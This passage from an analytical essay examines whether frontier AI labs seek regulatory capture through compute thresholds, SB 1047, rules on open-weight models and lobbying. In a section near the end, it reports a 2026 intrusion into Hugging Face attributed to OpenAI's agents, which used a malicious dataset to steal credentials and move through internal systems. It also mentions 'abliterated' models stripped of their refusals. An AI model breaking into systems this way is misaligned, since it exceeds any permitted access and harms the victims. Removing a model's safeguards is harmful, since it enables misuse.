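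Federal policy could upset these state rules. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers California's and New York's laws prime targets. A newer federal order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to choose the compute figure, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If Congress made that scheme compulsory, a single official would decide which companies it covered.

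### What a 10^26 run costs

If a chip performs 2.5 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 4 × 10^7 chip-hours and costs $80 million.

Those inputs are round numbers, but the result fits what Anthropic has disclosed. Amodei has said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI estimates from the model's benchmark scores that training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If "a few" means three, a 10^26 run at the same price would have cost about $83 million. Epoch's benchmark-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true cost could easily be $40 million or $180 million. None of these figures includes failed experiments or researchers' salaries.

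The price of training compute has probably fallen a long way. *Certified Safe* puts the cost of training GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at around $100 million each. Given Epoch's compute estimates, 10^26 operations would cost about $480 million at GPT-4's price and $200 million at Gemini's. The cost figures may not cover the same things, so they don't give a reliable rate of decline.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a better estimate of the rate. In its median scenario, the compute used in the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year while spending on hardware grows about threefold, so each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute every year. At that rate, a run that cost $80 million in 2024 would cost about $14 million in 2028. Part of the gain comes from longer runs, so $14 million is probably too low. If prices halved every two years instead,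 the figure would be $20 million. Crossing the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of the compute, would cost $2 million or less.

Cheaper training weakens the defence that a licence costs little compared with the model. A $20 million compliance cost adds a quarter to the cost of an $80 million training run but doubles the cost of a $20 million one. A start-up could meet the state laws' light duties in either case. If legislators replaced those duties with a licence and kept the same compute threshold, the licence would cover a very different group of companies in 2028 from the one they had in mind.

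### How many models will cross

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each compute threshold. They project the world's total AI computing, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case, and assume that developers use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release. They then divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

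| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch's median forecast is similar, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one.

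Kumar and Manning's forecast for the lower threshold fits the early evidence well. Their medians were 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, and Epoch's mid-2025 count of 33 is about halfway between. The forecasts for the higher threshold are harder to check. According to the July 2026 Mondaq article, "only a handful" of models had passed 10^26, which would be fewer than the ten or so that Epoch expected by the start of that year, but this is weak evidence because the article lists no models. Either developers have scaled up more slowly than the forecasts assumed, or they no longer publish enough for outsiders to count. In 2025, Epoch was already unable to give a figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

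The effect claim is about companies, which neither forecast counts. If a dozen rich labs trained all 81 of the models forecast for 2028, the rule would still burden only rich labs. In Kumar and Manning's model, if the largest run uses half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can work at that scale, but if it uses 5 percent, there is room for twenty. Kumar and Manning expect the field to widen, citing the arrival of xAI, Inflection and Mistral. The thresholds would then cover more companies, though a firm that can pay for one of the year's largest runs is not a typical start-up.

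### Dangerous models below the line

As compute gets cheaper, more firms cross a fixed threshold, but better algorithms let a firm build an equally capable model and stay below it. *Certified Safe* reports that the compute used in training has grown more than fourfold a year and that algorithms have improved about as quickly. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years, below both the EU and American thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "effective compute", which adjusts for such gains. But an inspector can count operations much more easily than measure an algorithm's efficiency.

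Epoch tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose true compute it knew. The method put DeepSeek-V2, from a Chinese developer, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V2 had scored about as well as models that used more than four times the compute.

Bommasani and colleagues give further reasons to distrust the count of training compute. It leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions, which developers increasingly expand to improve results. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a practice called distillation, and it is unclear how much of the large model's compute should count. Training compute also doesn't measure how widely people use a model. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the focus on FLOP misplaced and points to sparse training, which reduces the arithmetic needed. These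 criticisms are sound, but they do not provide another number that a company can know before it starts training. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend using compute more modestly, as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

If small runs can produce dangerous models, the obvious response is to lower the threshold, but that would greatly strengthen the claim that regulation would in effect favor large companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring above 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25. Scher's proposal would ban training above 10^24 and regulate it from 10^22. At 2024 prices, a run of 10^24 would have cost about $800,000 and one of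 10^22 about $8,000, which many university departments could afford.

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state may then need more legislation. They could be right. A rule that covers small developers because their models have become dangerous could protect the public and still favour incumbents, and Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture without proof that the industry had caused it.

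### Repairs

A spending test sets the threshold in dollars instead of FLOPs. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training cost of $100 million. New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to another Mondaq article. A spending test answers the part of the effect claim about cheaper computing, because reaching the threshold takes more compute as prices fall. On the estimates above, $100 million bought about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy between 5 and 7 × 10^26 in 2028. But this also lets increasingly capable models escape the rule. The original RAISE Act partly addressed this with a lower threshold of $5 million for models trained to match a larger one.

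A revenue test is a good answer to a different part of the claim, that crossing the threshold would ruin a young company. A developer can train a huge model and still have only light duties until its sales reach $500 million, even if it has raised billions from investors. New York's amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test, so a newcomer that had spent $200 million of its investors' money on compute no longer counted as a large developer. That change favours challengers over incumbents. But established labs also gain, because the same amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

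Legislators can also regulate companies instead of individual models. The state laws already do this in part, since a large developer's safety framework covers all its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. Whether small firms are exempt then depends on how the law measures companies. Bommasani and colleagues advise against customary measures such as the number of employees, by which Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might count as small. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. Measures of size can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, possibly including Aramco, which has a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

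The states avoid the last problem by applying the heavy duties only to developers with both high compute and high revenue. The tradeoff is that a small company with a dangerous model has light duties if it trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and none if it didn't. Any exemption broad enough to rebut the effect claim will also spare some risky developers, so people who think small developers are dangerous will keep pressing to narrow it.

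Scheduled revision is meant to keep compute thresholds current. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold out of date, and points out that the European Commission can change the EU's number by delegated act, without a new law. California's method is slower because only the legislature can change the definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, taking account of academics, industry and open-source developers. Officials could use a revision to raise the threshold to help small firms or lower it for safety. The frontier labs will have the most data to offer in support of whichever change they want.

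Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that adjusts automatically. A regulator would cover every new model trained over the next three months, for example, with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model at the start of that period. They expect this to cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Such a threshold would address the worry about cheaper computing without giving officials any discretion. As they acknowledge, its merits depend on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, when its training compute might be a hundredth of the largest model's and it might no longer be covered.

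The EU's default test is a compute threshold of 10^25, but the regulator can also consider a model's benchmark results, training data or reach, for instance whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can issue alerts about models below the threshold. These powers help the EU cover efficient models that use less compute, but they also give officials the discretion that worried Stigler's successors. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the model escapes the heavier duties if the Commission agrees. That could help a small firm, though it would have to pay for the evidence and persuade the regulator to accept it.

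## Why open-weight developers object most

A company as rich as Meta could pay for any test a regulator required, so a compute threshold alone would not stop it from publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters). But it could not comply if the law also required it to switch off a model that people had already downloaded.

### Duties after release

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, so it can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. If the model turns out to be dangerous, OpenAI can withdraw it for everyone. Customers never receive the weights, so they can adapt the model only in ways that OpenAI offers and can check. A law that made a company monitor users, withdraw models, prevent modification and take responsibility for later versions would mostly require things that a closed lab already does or could start doing.

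An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, so its developer never sees the requests. Existing copies keep working even if the developer takes down the download page. Anyone can retrain a copy and pass it on to people the developer doesn't know. Developers can attach licence terms that forbid harmful uses, but they can only sue violators they can identify.

Open-weight developers can test a model, publish a safety plan and protect the weights from theft until release about as well as closed labs can. Their strongest objection is therefore to duties that continue after release, not to regulation in general. In a letter about California's SB 1047, Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI supported the bill's goals but said that developers could not responsibly certify what other people would do with their models. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot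 guarantee that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. They added that controlling users would seriously harm those users' privacy.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a word processor gives a kidnapper almost no help in writing a note, while SB 1047 was about models that might greatly help someone build a weapon. A developer that published such a model would bear more responsibility than the maker of a word processor, even though it could not control its users any better.

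### How SB 1047 changed

Legislators rewrote these duties several times in SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it in September 2024, which shows how hard they are to write fairly. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have given developers duties for models above its thresholds ("covered" models) and for copies and modified versions of them ("derivatives").

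| Provision | April 2024 | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown must reach | All copies and derivatives in the possession or control of "a person" | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its developer | Never | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million |
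| Standard for preventing harm | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Remedies the bill names | Include deletion and shutdown | Include deletion and shutdown | Neither |

The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was the hardest on open-weight developers. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut down every copy and derivative on any computer in the possession of "a person". An open-weight developer could comply if "a person" meant the developer, but if it meant anyone, the developer would have needed a shutdown switch in every downloaded copy. A developer could avoid these duties by showing that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, including any that outside experts might bring out by modifying the model.

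Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised amendments to make this clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in August that the bill's text did not match this assurance, because the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives.

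The firm was right about the grammar, but the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a court might well have decided that downloaded copies were outside the duty. The final version removed the doubt. The firm was wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law. The June text placed duties for covered models only on people who had trained one or had fine-tuned one (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

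The committee itself pointed out a different problem with that threshold. The original developer remained responsible for the model's safety until someone else had done that much fine-tuning. Yet according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The committee compared this with a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training data, which is 65 million times as much. It doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications.

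Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would have no duties as its developer, and no agency could lower that figure. This protected people who adapt open models but not the companies that publish them.

Those companies gained more from two other amendments. One replaced a standard that Mozilla had called open-ended with "reasonable care", which depends on whether a developer behaved sensibly. The other limited the bill to harms that the developer had caused or "materially enabled". A developer would therefore not be liable if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without the developer's help.

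Read literally, the final definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded most of the modified models people make. This was probably a drafting error, since the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version.

### Objections that survived

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It required developers to test for this risk and to consider in those tests what would happen if someone removed the model's safeguards.

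No redrafting could have made this part of the bill neutral. A closed lab can count its filters and account checks as safeguards because users cannot switch them off, but an open developer cannot rely on safeguards that any user can remove. The same model could therefore be safe enough to sell as a service but too dangerous to publish. Developers also had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance every year while a covered model remained in public use. A closed lab could end that duty by retiring the model, but an open developer might never be able to.

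Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, welcomed the August amendments but still opposed the bill. They thought it would push developers toward closed models and entrench the dominance of large companies. They also argued that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator to protect their power. It is hard to address both concerns, because exempting small firms leaves the regulator dealing with a few large companies, while covering small firms burdens them.

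Their argument about geography is stronger. A California restriction would not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous derivative, which Californians could then download.

Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI said the amendments seemed to be "more about optics than substance", according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). He thought they might appease a couple of leading AI companies but did little for academics and open-source developers. His criticism was too harsh on the shutdown amendment, which removed a duty that open developers could not have met, but he was right that closed models still had an easier path to release. A coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, objected more broadly that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Roll Call (2024) listed Google and Mozilla among the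 bill's opponents, so opposition was not confined to companies that gave their models away.

The committee estimated that SB 1047's threshold was roughly ten times the compute of the most advanced models, so the bill would have covered no open model that existed at the time. California's later law, SB 53, avoided most of the problem because it does not make large developers liable for the harm their models do, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* points out. An open-weight developer can publish a safety framework as easily as Anthropic can, though it will hear about fewer incidents. Amodei's 2026 plan would bring the problem back, because the government could block a release based on test results. If the tests accounted for the removal of safeguards, as they should, open models would fail more often.

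### Four months behind

Closed labs have a commercial reason to want such a rule. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. On that estimate, a lab that spends $1 billion on a model has about four months to earn it back before customers can get an equally good open model from anyone with enough chips to run it. Mozilla promotes open source, so it has a reason to report a small gap, but a small gap also helps closed labs when they warn Washington about Chinese competition.

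Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and they undercut American rivals on price. Once a developer publishes a model, any company with the right hardware can sell access to it, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of running it. A closed lab is the only source of its model and must recover the cost of training it. Customers can also run an open model on their own machines and adapt it to their work. Tom's Hardware does not say how large the discount is, and it would depend on the task and on how busy a customer keeps its chips.

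Amodei wants new models kept out of AI research for 60 to 90 days. If that delayed the next American model by as long, it could use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead over developers who did not follow the rule. American labs that agreed to slow down would then want limits on Chinese open models too, whether they feared those models or feared losing customers to them.

Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, doesn't think the labs' safety warnings are a pretext, but he does think the labs have a commercial motive. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies have little protection against cheaper rivals just as they seek money from the public. He worries that governments will let them form a "safety cartel". He prefers the EU's approach, in which the law sets the duties, and he thinks that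 shutting out Chinese AI completely would be a mistake. His argument gives legislators a reason not to let the labs write the rules, but it doesn't show whether open models are dangerous.

Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, agrees that the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety", but she finds the timing of their calls for a slowdown very suspicious. The calls came as Chinese models were undercutting American ones, but also after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the timing fits either motive. Amodei's fear of open models seems to predate the price war, since he warned the Senate about them in 2023, but the price war may still influence what he asks for.

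### The case for a strict rule anyway

If a closed lab discovers six months after release that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can withdraw the model that day. An open-weight developer can warn people but can't recall copies already downloaded. Pre-release tests will sometimes miss dangerous abilities, and better tools and training methods may later bring out others that nobody could have found at the time. Open-weight developers can't undo the release in any of these cases, and the people endangered include many who never used the model.

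Removing safeguards is also easy. Tom's Hardware reports that many "abliterated" models, which people have modified so they no longer refuse harmful requests, are available on Hugging Face. Defenders say the practice helps security researchers understand how AI behaves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, finds this plausible but doesn't "really buy it", because she thinks the harm outweighs the benefit once such models are public.

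If a published model could help cause mass casualties, a rule against publishing it could be worth having even if it also gave OpenAI and Anthropic a larger market. Carpenter and Moss would call such a rule weak capture at most. A legislator could accept that the labs were lobbying for selfish reasons and still vote for it.

The strength of this argument depends on the added risk, meaning the harm that people could do with the open model but not with search engines, closed models or existing open models. SB 1047 used a similar test, excluding harms based on information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. There is good evidence that people can remove safeguards, but weaker evidence that doing so has led to much additional serious harm. Flick says that abliteration does not make a model more capable, and that the answers it unlocks may be inaccurate. Neither point offers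 much reassurance about future models, which could already be capable enough to be dangerous when someone removes their safeguards.

Competition from China also reduces the added risk of many American releases, because people can already download Chinese models that are at least as good. The first public model with some dangerous ability could add a lot of risk, so a strict rule is easiest to justify for open models that are ahead of everything already public. Those models also threaten the closed labs most. An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, and if they remained four months behind, it might delay the danger by only a few months. That could still give software companies enough time to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find, but it would probably not be long enough to develop a vaccine.

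### The open model at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave open-weight developers their best practical argument. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that the guardrails on American models had hampered the company's defence. Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the main point but describes the events more precisely.

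The attackers got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected them. To work out what they had done, the company set AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried frontier models through their developers' paid services, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. No stolen credentials or attack data left its systems during the analysis.

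The open model GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate the attack but was not needed to detect it. The company did not name the providers that had blocked it, and it did not yet know that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI (2026) announced five days later.

Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it had signed the letter against SB 1047, so it had reason to publicise this. But the company is restrained in its account, saying the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Closed labs could partly solve the problem by giving vetted security teams less restricted access, but that would take time to arrange, and defenders would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

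The incident is better evidence against a broad ban on open weights than against a narrow one. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a rule covering only future models with new dangerous abilities would have left it available. A broader American ban would not have bound its Chinese developer either. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, treats the episode as a case of American reliance on Chinese AI. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing capable models, the next American company in Hugging Face's position would have fewer alternatives to Chinese models.

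## What the labs have asked governments to do

Closed labs have a commercial reason to want strict rules on open models, but that does not show they have asked for them. If frontier labs support regulation because it would hold back their rivals, we would expect them to push for binding rules that burden those rivals more than themselves, resist changes that remove the advantage, such as exemptions for small developers, and keep asking for such rules after politicians lose interest.

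A lab that mainly wanted to be left alone would ask for voluntary standards, narrow definitions and a light federal law that overrides state laws. If it succeeded, Carpenter and Moss would call the result corrosive capture. Some requests fit both this pattern and that of a lab trying to hold back newcomers. A lab that backs a law requiring only what it already does gives up almost nothing, while newcomers still have to do work to comply.

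### OpenAI in Brussels

Five weeks after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed that OpenAI had worked to weaken the EU's AI Act. Perrigo had obtained the European Commission's records through freedom of information requests. Most of the lobbying took place in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three employees met Commission officials that June, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper.

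OpenAI wanted to keep its general-purpose systems out of the EU AI Act's "high risk" category, which carried strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a white paper, it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have put a system in the category if its text or images could pass for human work, and argued that labelling rules would be enough. It also asked for freedom to update systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment, and for exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

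The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

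This looks much more like an attempt to keep rules weak than to exclude anyone. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, which are often smaller than those that build the models. Small firms could therefore have been left with duties that the large ones escaped. But a start-up that built its own general-purpose model would have gained the same relief as OpenAI. Two people whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for a provision that would exempt it.

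The documents don't prove that Altman misled the Senate. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before he testified, it concerned a much weaker model, and he told senators that licences were for future systems. OpenAI said it had commented at policymakers' request. Altman's remarks to reporters in London the same month as his testimony are harder to reconcile with it. He said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI also only partly succeeded, since the final Act still placed duties on the largest general-purpose models.

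### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed the interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two members of the team coded the transcripts independently.

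Most of the experts feared weak rules, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Two doubted that it was happening. One, an economist, said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other thought that developers were not yet seeking a protected market because they had not yet commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, as Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. The third, a former congressional staffer, described a milder form of exclusion, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law so that they avoid further spending while competitors have to catch up.

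The channels that the experts named most often were:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting the company's own safety policy as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and formal lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research or supplying its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
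| Status | 7 | Politicians' deference to well-known executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping press coverage that reaches policymakers |

The table that the interviewer showed may have prompted some of these answers, and 17 interviews cannot measure how much any channel changes policy. But the experts' fears fit other evidence from the time. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. The current staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and European interviewees thought that large companies had more control over these associations than small ones did. A lab could therefore support a rule in public while its trade association opposed it.

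Companies seem to have less influence through formal public comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether businesses overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information related to AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. However, they counted citations, and a company's most persuasive evidence may be its own unpublished test results, which it can describe in a meeting.

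A much broader and more alarming study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), searched news coverage of major international AI events for known methods of corporate influence. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers used 27 established patterns and compared the industry's techniques to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The argument they found most often was that regulation stifles innovation, which is an argument for weaker rules. News stories can show that companies used these methods, but not that the methods changed policy.

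### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was close to the kind of rule that critics say the labs want, since closed labs could meet its conditions more easily than open-weight developers could. If OpenAI had wanted a barrier against cheaper rivals, it could have supported the bill, but its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener in August 2024 to oppose it. Kwon argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk said that California should probably pass it.

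Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to rely mainly on penalizing companies after they caused harm, rather than enforcing detailed requirements beforehand. The August amendments adopted much of this. Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The changes made the bill less burdensome for every large developer, and a lab that wanted to use a strong regulator against its rivals would be unlikely to ask legislators to drop the agency.

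Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, though legislators had set the high threshold partly to protect start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, but so had Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and several Democratic members of Congress, so the veto is poor evidence of how much influence any of them had.

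During the SB 1047 debate Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI models was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, treat this as part of a pattern. They argue that companies use safety techniques to steer regulators away from binding law and toward standards that the industry controls. In their account of testing, the argument runs in a loop:

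1. Companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, so their voluntary promises to act on the results look sufficient.
2. They also describe the science of testing as young, so governments should fund research before they legislate.
3. The research makes the tests look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary promises.

OpenAI had likewise told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent". Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying. They also apply the argument to open-weight developers. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047, and Google asked the EU in 2021 to exempt open-source software from the AI Act. The final Act did so, except for some sensitive uses.

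The argument's weakness is that the science really was young. Amodei had warned senators in 2023 that regulation without good measurement would be a rubber stamp, and a sincere person could want the research to come first. Anthropic's later conduct is a better test. If it had cited immature science only to delay regulation, it would be expected to keep doing so in 2026, but that year it asked for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases.

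### Altman's second hearing

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, wanted light regulation, like that of the early internet. When senators asked how harmful it would be for the US to adopt a heavy-handed, EU-style system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this with his 2023 endorsement of licensing, and Fortune (2025) called the new testimony "worlds away" from his earlier testimony.

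The reversal is a little less stark given the wording of the question, since few witnesses would defend a process that a senator had already called heavy-handed. But Altman's other answers also suggested a reversal. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) includes an exchange in which Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set AI standards. The three other witnesses, from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He accepted the need for some guardrails, agreed with Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk, and later asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

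Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), began by saying that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". He asked the senators for fairly ordinary things: help building data centres and their supply chain, permits for electricity, visas for skilled researchers, and legal clarity about training models and offering services.

The reversal is hard to fit with the claim that Altman wanted licensing in order to shut out competitors. If that had been his aim, he would have had more reason to ask for it in 2025 than in 2023, because by then OpenAI had strong new rivals, including xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In a comparison of the two hearings that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Peter Wildeford guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. On that reading, Altman asked for licences when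 senators liked the idea and dropped the request when Cruz's party took over.

The clearest case of labs asking for binding restrictions on rivals but not on themselves involves Chinese AI companies. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and suggested that the US and its closest allies ban Chinese-made models that created security risks. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back the same competitors. Both companies gave national security reasons, and export controls have often had support from both American parties.

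### Overriding the states

In the same submission, OpenAI asked for a voluntary federal partnership that would exempt companies from state AI laws. In the following months, Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

Replacing state laws with federal ones can be reasonable if the federal law sets real requirements, since 50 conflicting sets of rules would burden small developers most. A ten-year ban on state regulation with no federal standard to replace it would have reduced the labs' duties without keeping any competitors out of the market.

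The labs' positions on the two main state laws of 2025 grew closer over the year. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the EU code by then, while Meta had refused. In December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing to bring it close to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the act and called for federal legislation.

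Rodrigo Ochigame, whose work on corporate AI ethics Yew and Judge use, thinks that technology companies most prefer purely voluntary rules, followed by rules that require technical adjustments without much conflict with profits. SB 53 fits the second kind, because it made Anthropic and OpenAI publish the sort of safety policy they already had. OpenAI may have held out longer for voluntary rules. But companies that wanted to exclude newcomers would have asked for a lower revenue threshold, whereas Anthropic's endorsement depended on an exemption for small developers.

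### Ball's claim and SB 813

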